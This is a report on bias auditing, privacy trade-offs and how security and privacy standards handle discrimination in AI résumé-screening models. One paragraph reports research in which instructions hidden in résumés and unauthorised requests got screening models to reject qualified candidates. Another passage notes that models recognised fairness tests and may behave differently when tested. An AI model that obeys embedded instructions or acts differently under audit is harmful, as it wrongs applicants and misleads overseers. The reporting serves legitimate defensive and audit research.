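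Whether a test reveals bias can also depend on how much detail it includes. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that models instructed to avoid bias showed very little of it in simple hiring tests. When the prompts included a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates grew to as much as 12 percentage points, always favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds for the decisions, so reading it did not expose the bias.

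In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study is careful and provides the best evidence that a name alone now has little effect on a simple judgement. Its prompts were minimal and the only signal was a name, so it does not contradict Karvonen and Marks. The models also identified the obvious tests as fairness tests, so some of the results may reflect how models behave when they detect a test.

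The order of the candidates had at least as large an effect as ethnicity in that study. When models ranked four candidates, the first on the list gained 0.11 places. Roy and colleagues found an order effect in the other direction. When their four models compared two résumés, they picked the stronger one more often if it came second, and two of the models picked it less than half the time if it came first. Names had no significant overall effect in their study, although they found individual cases where two résumés that differed only in surname scored 55 and 78. They searched for these cases after the fact, so the cases show that scores can be unstable, but not that there is a pattern against one group. Order could still produce such a pattern if an employer sorts applications by surname, because the same families would be at the top of every list.

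Having a person check the results may not help much. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés with recommendations from a simulated AI. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people with no AI or a neutral one chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates, while those with a severely biased AI picked the candidates it recommended about 90% of the time.

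These experiments tested general models. An employer that fine-tunes a model on 10,000 of its own decisions adds any bias in those decisions, so small gaps in a published audit are weak evidence that the fine-tuned model is fair.

### Is bias a failure of integrity?

Biased data can pass integrity checks, because integrity, as security engineers use the word, concerns improper modification. The record that a recruiter rejected a woman is accurate, since he or she did reject her, and the hospitals' cost figures were accurate too. A checksum, which reveals whether a file has changed since it was saved, would confirm that all these records were intact. One could define integrity more broadly, to require that data suit its purpose, and so treat bias as an integrity problem, but the usual integrity controls do not check for that.

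The objection does hold when someone has tampered with the data. Recruiters hired 120 of the 300 women who mentioned netball. If an intruder changes 60 of those hires to rejections, the recorded hiring rate falls from 40% to 20%, and a model trained on the altered records learns the lower rate. This is data poisoning, an ordinary integrity failure, and a log of changes should show the 60 edits.

An outsider could get the same result without changing a record. If someone submitted 300 well-qualified fake applications that mentioned netball and never answered the phone, recruiters would properly reject them all, and the employer would have 120 hires from 600 applications, again 20%. Authenticating applicants would make the attack harder, because the attacker would need 300 convincing identities, but it would also put off some real applicants.

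A fairness test on the finished model would show a similar gap whether the cause was an intruder, fake applicants or prejudiced recruiters. The employer would need its security logs to tell these causes apart, so conventional controls are useful even when they do not prevent the harm.

Deliberate bias can also enter through instructions to a model. Roy and colleagues had users without the necessary permission ask models that screen job candidates to change decisions, including to reject candidates who met every requirement. With no rules about who could ask for this, the requests succeeded about 65% of the time, and instructions hidden in a résumé succeeded about 96% of the time. Stating each user's permissions in the prompt, and separating requests and résumé text from the system's own instructions, cut these rates to about 1% for the requests and under 6% for the hidden instructions. Access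 rules can therefore make screening fairer, but an administrator whom the rules allow to order a rejection can still do so for a discriminatory reason.

### Defining security to include fairness

Another reply is to widen the definition of security to include treating groups fairly. This has some merit, since an applicant rejected by a biased model may be worse off than one whose phone number leaks. Companies already have security teams, budgets and regular audits, so the wider definition would at least make someone responsible for unfair results.

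Defining bias as a security failure would help only if new tests came with it, because the existing controls would still not detect bias. Buyers might also assume that a product that passed a security audit had been tested for discrimination, when the auditor had examined only passwords, permissions and keys.

Access control decides one request at a time, whereas those tests compare results across many requests. None of the 2,000 requests in the hiring example broke a fairness rule on its own, and the ratio of 0.4 appears only in the combined results. Fairness rules are also harder to write than access rules. A computer can enforce a rule that only human resources staff may open a file, but no useful model could satisfy a rule that demanded equal precision, detection, false-positive and selection rates for groups A and B. Somebody has to choose which of these rates to equalise, and that choice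 affects who is harmed by the model's mistakes. A security team has no special expertise in making it.

The tests also require information that access control does not. To calculate false-positive rates, the employer has to know which rejected applicants were qualified, but it never saw them do the job. Even the selection ratio requires knowing each applicant's group, which the employer may not have recorded.

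## Measuring and reducing bias, and the conflict with privacy

An employer that knows each applicant's demographic group can test a model for bias by comparing its results between groups. New York City bars employers from using software that largely decides who gets hired or promoted unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

### Running a bias test

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the method in a rule that took effect in July 2023. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) describes these steps:

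1. The auditor collects results from real use of the software. If there are too few for a statistically significant test, the auditor may use test data, and the published summary must explain why.
2. The auditor sorts applicants by sex, by ethnicity and by the two combined, and counts those whose group is unknown.
3. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate.
4. The auditor divides each selection rate by the highest one, which gives the impact ratio.
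5. The employer publishes the results on its website.

In DCWP's example, the software selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), an impact ratio of 0.98.

If the software gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) objected in *Local Law 144* that this can miss differences elsewhere in the score range. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median of 60. If 200 men and 50 women score above 80, and the employer interviews only those people, the impact ratio is 1 although men get four times as many interviews. The employer should measure the impact ratio at the cut-off it uses.

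Impact ratios also don't measure mistakes. To compare detection rates, the tester has to know who was qualified, which *P2NIA* (2025) calls a strong assumption. An employer could find out by interviewing a random sample of the people its model rejects, though few would want to pay for this.

A test result applies only to the model and the applicants tested. An employer that retrains the model or starts advertising in new places needs to test again, so a yearly test is too infrequent for a model that changes every month. New York City's yearly testing rule may also be weakly enforced. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025.

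### How many applicants a test needs

In DCWP's example, the software selects seven of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. Their impact ratio is 0.79, just under four-fifths. Selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still publish its size and selection rate.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that when a group is very small, even the largest gap may not be conclusive evidence of bias. Suppose a model rejects 60% of all applicants. By chance, it would reject every member of a group of three 22% of the time (0.6³) and every member of a group of six 4.7% of the time, just below the usual 5% significance threshold.

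Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for planning a test. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *U* between two groups, with a 5% significance level, the tester needs about

*n* = (2.8 × (σ<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>) / *U*)²

people in total. For a selection rate *s*, σ is √(*s*(1 − *s*)). If the true rates are 50% and 40%, the test needs about 770 people. If they are 50% and 48%, it needs about 19,600, nearly twice as many as the employer's 10,000 past applications.

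For a detection rate *t* in a group where a share *p* is qualified, σ is √(*t*(1 − *t*)/*p*), because only qualified applicants count toward the rate. If half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified, detecting a gap between 80% in group A and 70% in group B takes about 2,000 people, nearly two-thirds of whom should come from group B.

Auditors should publish a range of plausible values with each result. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared pass-or-fail verdicts from the same models run with different numerical settings. Six of the 17 verdicts whose range included the pass mark changed, and none of the other 43 did. The researchers made this comparison after seeing their results, but the pattern is what one would expect.

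### Testing without protected attributes

Privacy rules push organisations to collect as little data on sex and ethnicity as possible and to restrict access to what they hold, so the people who test for bias often lack this data.

Deleting the information from the model's inputs does not remove the bias. In the netball example, the model without a field for sex still gave women a lower average probability of being hired than men, 0.484 against 0.52. If the employer has also deleted the field from its records, it cannot calculate either average.

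Asking applicants to volunteer their sex and ethnicity leaves gaps in the data. DCWP's example excludes 250 people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rule does not let auditors fill such gaps by inference. Suppose a model shortlists 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. If all the men state their sex but only 500 women do, and the model shortlisted 250 of those women, the measured selection rate is 50% for both sexes, although the true rate for women is 0.8 times the rate for men.

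Testers who don't have data on people's ethnicity can estimate it. A common method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname and location with census tables to estimate the probability that they belong to each of six ethnic categories. Errors in these estimates can distort the measured bias. Suppose a model shortlists 50% of 1,000 people in group A and 20% of 1,000 in group B, and the tester guesses the group correctly 80% of the time. The 1,000 people labelled A include 800 from A and 200 from B, so the model shortlisted 440 of them. By the same reasoning, it shortlisted 260 of the 1,000 labelled B. The measured rates are therefore 44% and 26%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.59 instead of the true 0.4.

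Errors in guessing people's groups can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose half of group B live in areas where nearly everyone belongs to that group. The model marks down applicants from those postcodes, so it shortlists 10% of them and 30% of the rest of group B. A tester who guesses from postcodes labels only the first half as B, and the measured ratio is then 0.10 to 0.43, or 0.23. The model's and the tester's errors are related because both rely on postcodes, so a bias test based on guesses does not always understate the gap.

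### Three places to intervene

An employer that finds a gap can change the training data, the training or the decisions.

**Data.** Reweighing makes some training records count more than others. In the earlier example, recruiters hired 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 equally qualified women. If each hired woman and each rejected man counts as 1.25 records, and each hired man and each rejected woman as 0.83, the weighted hiring rate is 50% for both sexes. The weights would be the same if the men really had been better qualified, so the employer has to decide that the old decisions were unfair before using the weights. The employer could also add artificial records for a small group.

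Developers can train a model under a fairness constraint, for example that error rates for men and women must be within one percentage point of each other. The program trains the model, measures the gap, raises the penalty for mistakes on the group with the higher error rate, and trains again. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) reports that such training is often little better than ordinary training, so it is still worth testing the finished model.

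**Decision thresholds.** The employer can use different cut-off scores for different groups without changing the model, so this also works for a model it has bought. In the earlier example, the employer shortlists 500 people from group A and 200 from group B with a single cut-off of 70. Raising the cut-off to 75 for group A removes 100 people, and lowering it to 60 for group B adds 100. Suppose 60 of the people removed and 25 of the people added are qualified.

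| | A, cut-off 70 | B, cut-off 70 | A, cut-off 75 | B, cut-off 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 85% | 62% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 68% | 92.5% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% | 12% | 14% |

The impact ratio improves from 0.4 to 0.75, and the false-positive rates move much closer together. Precision and detection rates were equal across the two groups and now differ, which is mathematically unavoidable when base rates differ. The 100 people in group A who lose an interview, 60 of them qualified, are worse off, and so is the employer, whose shortlist of 700 now has 525 qualified people instead of 560.

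Separate cut-offs do not always reduce accuracy. In the earlier example of applicants with gaps in their work history, the model gave everyone with a gap a 33% chance of being suitable, although 60% of the 100 women were. With a cut-off of 50%, the employer would interview none of these women. If the employer lowered the cut-off to 30% for women, it would interview all 100 and find 60 suitable people. Discrimination law may still forbid an employer to set cut-offs by sex.

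Overall accuracy can hide which groups such changes harm. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, tested five methods covering data, training and decisions. Overall accuracy stayed within one to three percentage points, but accuracy for individual subgroups changed by as much as 33 points.

### Private training and small groups

Methods that protect privacy can make bias worse. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2019) describes models trained to recognise handwritten digits after the number of eights in the training data was cut from 5,851 to 500. Without privacy protection, the model recognised 97% of eights and 99% of twos. With differentially private training at ε = 6.23, it recognised 77% of eights and 98% of twos. Differentially private training also reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned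 people in models that classified faces, and more for African-American English in models that classified the sentiment of tweets.

The cause is the clipping and noise in private training. A random sample of 256 images contained only two or three eights, so the model depended heavily on each one. Early in training, the average gradient for eights had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits. With a limit of 1, clipping reduces a gradient of 12 to a twelfth of its length and a gradient of 3 to a third. The noise is the same size for every group, so it more easily obscures the gradients of a group with few examples. Clipping without noise left accuracy on eights at 93%, so clipping alone does not explain the drop to 77%.

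Later work confirmed the effect but found it less consistent. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, compared private and ordinary models on six datasets, mostly at ε = 5. Private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of them. Results often differed on other measures. On one set of income data, for instance, the accuracy gap widened but the AUC gap did not. Another team had suggested that the problem mostly disappears if developers tune the training settings, such as the step size, specifically for the private model. Demelius and colleagues found that this always improved overall performance but removed the extra accuracy gap on only one dataset. Testing settings on the real data also reduces privacy.

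Suleymanov and colleagues found that private training reduced membership inference to about the level of guessing in most cases, but sometimes made a model useless for part of the population. In one test on a bank's marketing records, accuracy fell by 35 to 40 percentage points for customers with the favourable outcome, in both age groups, and rose slightly for the others, probably because a noisy model mostly predicts the more common outcome. In hiring, such a model could reject qualified applicants from every group. It can also look fairer, because rejecting everyone produces equal error rates across groups.

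### Fairness constraints and membership inference

Methods that reduce bias can weaken privacy. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained models with and without a constraint that error rates be equal across groups, then ran membership inference on each subgroup. On artificial data, the worst-served subgroup made up about 2% of the records. The constraint raised the model's accuracy on that subgroup's training records from 48% to 81%, but only from 42% to 54% on new records, because the model had met the constraint largely by memorising. The accuracy of membership inference rose from 61% to 68% on that subgroup and hardly changed on the others.

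The tradeoff was even worse for a subgroup that made up 2.7% of a dataset of law student records. The accuracy of membership inference rose from 71% to 82%, while the model's accuracy on people in the subgroup it had not been trained on rose only from 10.8% to 11.8%. Chang and Shokri set the inference thresholds using the true membership lists, so a real attacker would probably do worse.

In an experiment on artificial data, adjusting decisions after training avoided the extra memorisation. However, it equalised errors by lowering one subgroup's accuracy from 85.6% to 48.4%, and the worst-served subgroup's accuracy improved little.

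Suleymanov and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on ten versions of six real datasets and found that improving fairness did not consistently reduce privacy. Training under a constraint reduced membership risk in random forests, which combine many decision trees, but did poorly with single trees and neural networks. Reweighing usually reduced the risk a little. Across methods, the smallest subgroups were the most exposed. In a simplified model, the effect of one person's record on the prediction for that person is proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the subgroup, so the effect is about 20 times as large in a group of 50 as in a group of 1,000.

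These experiments used small tables of data and simple models, and a fine-tuned language model may behave differently. But small groups fared badly in both kinds of experiment, so more records from them should help with both problems, although that means collecting more sensitive data.

### Testing bias on protected data

An employer can run a bias test without spreading the data by letting an outside organisation hold the protected attributes. The employer sends it application numbers and decisions and receives only the rates. Applicants then have to trust that organisation as well as the employer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Airbnb uses an outside facilitator in a system that measures differences in booking acceptance.

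Osoba and colleagues describe a system at LinkedIn that uses encryption. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their ethnicity in a voluntary survey. That is too few for most tests, and the people who answer differ from those who don't, so LinkedIn combines the answers with BISG estimates. One team holds the resulting probabilities and another holds the model's results.

1. Each team encrypts its list of member numbers with its own key, and then encrypts the other team's list too. The order of the two keys does not matter, so a member has the same doubly encrypted number in both lists. The teams can match records without seeing whose they are.
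2. The product team encrypts its results with homomorphic encryption.
3. The testing team multiplies each encrypted result by the member's probability of belonging to a group, and adds these up. Someone with a 70% probability of being Hispanic counts as 0.7 of a person in that group.
4. The product team decrypts only the totals.

The system also randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers before use, which gives each answer a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 4.5. LinkedIn has used it on two ranking systems and found no statistically significant bias. That finding is weaker than it sounds because the test reports bias only if the groups' uncertainty ranges do not overlap, and ranges can overlap even when a difference is significant. The estimates also blur the groups, which tends to shrink the measured gaps between them, and the test leaves out residents of some states because of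 local privacy laws. Osoba and colleagues put the cost of testing the software at ten times or more that of an ordinary system.

Encrypted calculation does not protect the published totals, as the salary example showed, but the auditor can add random error to them. If the group sizes are already public, adding an error with a standard deviation of 1.4 to each count of people selected gives ε = 1 for one table. For 1,390 men this error hardly matters. For the 17 women in DCWP's example, an error of two people, which would happen about one time in seven, could put the impact ratio at 0.56 or 1.01 instead of 0.79. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes running the whole test on artificial records, but these have to reproduce small groups accurately, which private methods do least well.

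Most employers will probably do something simpler, for which conventional controls are well suited. The employer can ask applicants for their sex and ethnicity on a separate form, encrypt the answers and store them apart from the applications. Access rules can give a small testing team access to the answers and block recruiters and the screening program. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) recommends the same separation, with protected attributes available for auditing but never for scoring. Even LinkedIn's system depends on access control to keep each team out of the other's folder. A member of the testing team could still look up an applicant out of curiosity, but the employer can log every request and restrict the team to calculations on whole groups.

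## How standards and official guidance describe the gap

Most employers will follow a standard, or buy from a vendor that claims to follow one, rather than work out such arrangements themselves. It therefore matters which risks the standards cover.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, includes an appendix on how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software. According to NIST, the guidance available until then was "unable to" manage harmful bias adequately or comprehensively address membership inference, model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and other attacks on machine learning. NIST adds that earlier guidance did not consider the risks of a model trained outside the organisation's security controls, or trained for one purpose and then fine-tuned for another. These risks apply directly to the employer's screening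 model.

NIST's assessment is a judgement by specialists rather than a measurement. It is less critical of existing frameworks on privacy attacks than on bias, as NIST accepted that they partly addressed membership inference. NIST still recommends using its cybersecurity and privacy frameworks alongside the AI one, which seems right because the employer needs ordinary security too.

The appendix gives some reasons for the gap. Training data may not represent the setting where people will use the system, and there may be no correct answers to check the system's output against, as when an employer has no record of which rejected applicants were qualified. Developers may also struggle to decide what to test. Elsewhere the framework lists "secure and resilient", "privacy-enhanced" and "fair – with harmful bias managed" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI.

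### The instruction to revise the framework

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. In August 2026 NIST still described a revision as in progress, and the 2023 text remained online.

Nobody outside NIST can yet say what will happen to the framework's passages on bias. The instruction clearly covers the advice to use "demographically diverse teams", but it does not mention bias, and giving equally qualified applicants different scores is a mistake whatever one thinks of diversity programmes. However, the framework also warns that AI can amplify "inequitable" outcomes, and an editor searching for such words might well cut that sentence.

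Removing the passages would take away an official text that buyers can cite when asking a vendor for a bias test, but it would not change how any model behaves. Bias still appears in the privacy guidance that NIST finished in December 2026.

### Privacy risk without a breach

In the draft of version 1.1 of its Privacy Framework, a voluntary guide, NIST (2025) wrote that managing cybersecurity risk contributes to managing privacy risk but "is not sufficient", because privacy problems can arise without any security incident. A diagram shows the two kinds of risk overlapping, with events such as data theft or unauthorised access by employees in the overlap.

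NIST gives the smart electricity meter as an example of a privacy risk outside the overlap with security risks. Even when "operating as intended", a meter that records power use in fine detail can reveal what people do at home. Similarly, a screening model can be operating as intended when it reveals something about a past applicant to an authorised recruiter.

The draft also has a section on AI, which mentions training on data collected without people's consent, models that estimate personal attributes, attacks such as membership inference, and biases in systems that make important decisions about people. NIST counts discrimination among the harms that data processing can cause, so a privacy team using this framework could reasonably treat an unfair hiring model as its responsibility, though many probably would not think to.

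NIST (2026) released the final version on 8 December 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details*, reports that this version keeps the warnings about inferred details and bias, and connects them to steps such as assigning responsibility for privacy, reviewing policies as a system changes, and deciding how much personal data a model needs. These are sensible management steps, and the last would keep the cover letters out of training if the employer took it seriously, but they do not include a test that would find a gap between men and women.

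In *Mitigating Inference Risks with the NIST Privacy Framework*, Landis and Kroll (2024) examined whether following version 1.0 of the framework would have prevented four incidents in which someone had inferred information that an organisation thought it had protected. They concluded that the controls NIST had linked to the framework were insufficient. Of the framework's 100 specific outcomes, 57 matched or resembled an outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and only one of the 100 mentioned inference.

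The example given for that one outcome was decentralised processing, which is roughly what federated learning does. Decentralised processing would not change the answers recruiters get.

Four incidents are a small sample, and NIST does not intend the framework as a checklist that guarantees results and has since restructured it. The finding is still a useful warning about how privacy guidance gets written. Landis and Kroll show that much of it started from cybersecurity guidance, and it mostly covers unauthorised flows of information.

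### NIST's plan for a résumé-screening system

NIST has come closest to the hiring example in a project on SP 800-53, its catalogue of hundreds of security and privacy controls for federal systems. An overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to a particular kind of system. In January 2026, NIST issued an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, with two example uses (NIST, 2026). One is predicting when machines will need maintenance. The other is software that scans résumés, predicts candidates' success and automates the initial screening. The employer updates this software after interviews and hires.

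The outline assumes that the organisation already has NIST's moderate baseline, the standard set of controls for systems where a security failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. The baseline includes access rules, authentication and encryption, so NIST is asking what a résumé screener needs beyond these conventional controls. The outline discusses 11 controls in detail, six of which are not in the baseline, and proposes 48 more by title only.

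The table applies some of these controls to the employer's model. The assessments in the right-hand column are based on the evidence in earlier sections and do not come from NIST.

| Control | What it could do for the screening model | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give the training program its own account, which can read only the applications | The weights still retain information from what the program reads |
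| Prevent exfiltration | Test whether users can draw training data out through queries | Leaks that the tests miss |
| Real-time monitoring | Flag unusual patterns of queries | A membership test that needs one ordinary query |
| Output filtering | Remove phone numbers from answers | Paraphrased disclosures, and everything in the weights |
| Minimise personal information in training | Leave out the cover letters | Proxies for sex in the remaining data |
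| Differential privacy | Limit the influence of any one application | Learned bias, and leakage if ε is large |
| Impact analyses | Look for new bias when the employer changes the system | Bias that was there from the start |

In ordinary security, an exfiltration control stops files from leaving a network. NIST's outline extends it to training data that leaves "as a function of application usage", meaning through the model's answers. The outline recommends testing for such leaks and quotes NIST's own finding that extraction works better for attackers who already know more. An employer that followed this advice would be doing much the same as one that plants made-up records and tries to extract them.

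### Does the wider catalogue close the gap?

A security manager could fairly object that if the standard catalogue includes both output filtering and differential privacy, the fault lies with organisations that chose the wrong controls, not with security practice as a whole.

Access control, authentication and encryption do not address the privacy risks of AI systems, but security standards contain other controls that address some of them. NIST SP 800-53 includes output filtering and differential privacy, but its moderate baseline omits both, so an employer that wants these controls has to select them separately. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's statement that it "complies with SP 800-53" until the vendor lists the controls it uses.

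The protection a control gives also depends on its settings. The employer could select differential privacy and train with ε at 8, which allows almost any membership test. Many controls in the catalogue leave such values unspecified, and overlays exist partly to supply them. For vulnerability scanning, the January outline recommends a scan at deployment and after significant changes to the model. NIST could likewise recommend a range for ε and a unit of protection for differential privacy, but so far it has supplied only the control's title.

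Landis and Kroll's recommendations support the same conclusion. Some concern the choice of controls, and here they want NIST to link more of the existing ones to its privacy framework. Others concern the controls themselves, some of which protect only listed categories of personal information and so miss facts that someone can infer from other information.

The objection is much weaker for bias. The outline mentions bias once, when discussing impact analyses, where NIST warns that minor configuration changes could alter a model's behaviour, "potentially introducing bias". An impact analysis compares a system before and after a change. If a model shortlists 50% of group A and 20% of group B both before and after a software upgrade, the analysis would correctly report that the upgrade made no difference.

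Updating the model after interviews and hires, as in NIST's example, would not necessarily help. In the earlier example, the employer interviewed none of the women with gaps in their work history, although most were suitable. The data for the next update would therefore include no interviews or hires from this group, and repeated updates would provide no evidence that the model was wrong about them.

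The strongest version of the objection relies on another control, which requires quality metrics. NIST says that organisations should not be expected to deploy a model until it meets the metrics they have set. An employer could include a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 or a maximum gap in detection rates among these metrics, and its security process would then block a model that failed. This would be a good use of an existing procedure, but NIST describes the metrics in terms of reliability and resilience against known attacks, so the employer would have to think of adding a fairness metric itself. It would also have to choose between fairness measures that cannot all be equal across groups at once, and supply the data on applicants' sex and ethnicity that the test requires.

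NIST has not concluded that the catalogue is complete. It asked reviewers to point out gaps, including any that would need controls not yet in SP 800-53, and said it would revisit the assumption about the moderate baseline.

The work is also behind schedule. NIST had planned to publish a full draft of the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the latest draft after its update of 20 October 2026. NIST renamed the project that day because an executive order of 29 September had directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project's subject did not change. According to the page, the project aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and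 users, which leaves little room for a control on fairness.

### Why lists of attacks leave bias out

To build the overlays, NIST staff take each attack in the agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and look for controls in SP 800-53 that address it. The taxonomy is unlikely to include harms that can occur without an attacker, so staff following this method have no reason to look for controls against them.

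The 2025 edition of that taxonomy covers privacy well. The summary by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that it sorts attackers' goals by the property they try to violate: availability, integrity or privacy. It pairs each category of attack with countermeasures and assesses their limits. IAPP's *Privacy attacks on AI systems*, written for privacy professionals, picks out four kinds of privacy attack:

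- data reconstruction
- membership inference
- model extraction
- property inference, which means learning a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of the employer's applicants who mentioned an illness

According to the IAPP article, researchers had mapped many of these risks more than a decade earlier, and NIST's contribution was to organize them. That is very useful to a security team, which can plan a test for membership inference once it appears on an official, numbered list.

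On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition of its taxonomy of attacks, open for comment until 18 December. The new edition concentrates on attacks against agents, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as giving answers. The draft by Vassilev and colleagues lists "privacy breach", "data poisoning" and "evasion" as keywords, but neither the keywords nor the abstract mentions bias. That omission is reasonable in a taxonomy of attacks, because bias can come from people who are not attackers, such as prejudiced recruiters.

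NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, issued in December 2025, applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Extraction of training data falls under the first, but a model that marks down women without having been attacked does not fit under any of them.

Lists of attacks also go out of date. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. An employer that continuously monitored only for attacks would still miss learned bias. If it also monitored each group's selection rate, it might find a gap between groups months before a yearly audit did.

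### How US bank examiners approach it

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, starts from business risks rather than attacks. In November 2026 it issued a framework, announced in its *Super Intelligence* (2026), to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The OCC says examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. In its view, AI can introduce, amplify or modify risks in categories that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk.

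This position is compatible with NIST's appendix. Unlawful discrimination in lending was a compliance risk long before banks used machine learning, but NIST found that there was no adequate way to manage it in AI systems.

The OCC's framework has 16 components, including cybersecurity, privacy, compliance and data governance. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes what these four cover. Cybersecurity includes identity and access management and the integrity of data and models. Privacy includes permissible use, collecting less data, retention and deletion. Compliance covers the bank's legal obligations. AI does not change these obligations, but its complexity and opacity may make a violation harder to detect. Data governance includes whether the data is representative.

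If a bank uses a chatbot to help staff decide on loans, good access control would count in its favour under cybersecurity, but the bank could not use it to answer an examiner's questions about compliance. The OCC's approach has an advantage over a single list of security controls because it brings bias to the attention of people who already have the job of preventing discrimination, and who have budgets and lawyers.

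According to the law firm, the framework creates no enforceable requirements and mostly lists things a bank "may" do. It is also aimed mainly at generative AI and agents. A conventional credit-scoring model, the closest banking equivalent of the résumé screener, comes under separate guidance on model risk, which the OCC (2026) and other agencies updated in April to replace a 2011 version. Under that guidance, a model is a complex quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, and banks should match their checks to the risk their models pose.

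Morrison Foerster notes that, under the OCC framework, a bank may need to consider the new data that an AI system creates, including prompts, outputs and logs. In the hiring example, if the employer logs every query to its screening model for security, the log will contain new applicants' résumés and scores. The log is then a second store of personal data, and the employer will need access rules and a deletion date for it.

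### ISO, OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance

Outside the United States, and in most commercial contracts, buyers are more likely to ask about ISO standards. ISO/IEC 27001 sets out how organisations should manage information security, and auditors can certify them against it, as they did with Paradox.ai. The standard requires an organisation to assess the risk of losing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls in an annex, and its companion, ISO/IEC 27002, gives advice on each.

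Some of those controls go beyond the conventional ones. Data masking could remove names from the applications before training, and leakage prevention could filter the model's output. If the organisation had included extraction of data from the model in its risk assessment, an auditor could also ask about it as a threat to confidentiality. None of these measures covers unequal scores, so an organisation could legitimately hold a certificate even if its system had an impact ratio of 0.4.

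ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same kind of management system to AI. It requires organisations to assess the consequences an AI system could have for individuals and groups, and lists fairness and privacy among the objectives they might adopt. A buyer who cares about discrimination should therefore prefer a vendor with this certificate to one that has only ISO 27001. But the certificate covers the vendor's process for managing AI, and the standard sets no minimum impact ratio or maximum ε. A vendor could in principle find a gap between groups, document it, decide to accept it and keep its certificate, so the buyer should still ask for the test results.

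The AI Exchange of OWASP, a non-profit group that writes guidance on software security, describes how far ISO standards cover each AI security control. According to its notes, ISO 27002 covers control of access to a model well, but ISO standards do not yet cover methods that obscure training data, such as differential privacy. NIST's catalogue does include differential privacy, so whether "the standard" offers it depends on which standard the employer uses.

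The AI Exchange includes testing for unwanted bias as a security measure because a sudden bias may be a sign of tampering. It otherwise treats bias as outside its scope.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, went further in its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), which extends its checklist for cloud services to AI. The matrix includes an assessment of bias and fairness among its governance controls, alongside technical controls on models and data. The OWASP group and the Alliance disagree mainly about what security covers. An employer can use either group's guidance, but OWASP's leaves fairness testing to others.

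### Who does the work

NIST's recent guidance on managing risk across a whole organisation lists cybersecurity, privacy and AI as separate disciplines. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes a draft that would bring them together, so that executives can compare their risks and divide funding among them. The draft also places cybersecurity governance at the centre of all risk management. That may suit an organisation mainly worried about attacks, but in the hiring example it could mean that a security manager with no evidence about unequal scores reports to the board on the whole model.

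A plausible division of work for the employer looks like this.

| Question about the screening model | Team | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Who queried it last month? | Security | Access logs |
| Did anyone alter the recorded decisions? | Security | Change logs |
| May the employer train on the cover letters at all? | Privacy | Notices, consents and legal advice |
| Could a recruiter learn that a past applicant was ill? | Privacy, with data scientists | Extraction and membership tests |
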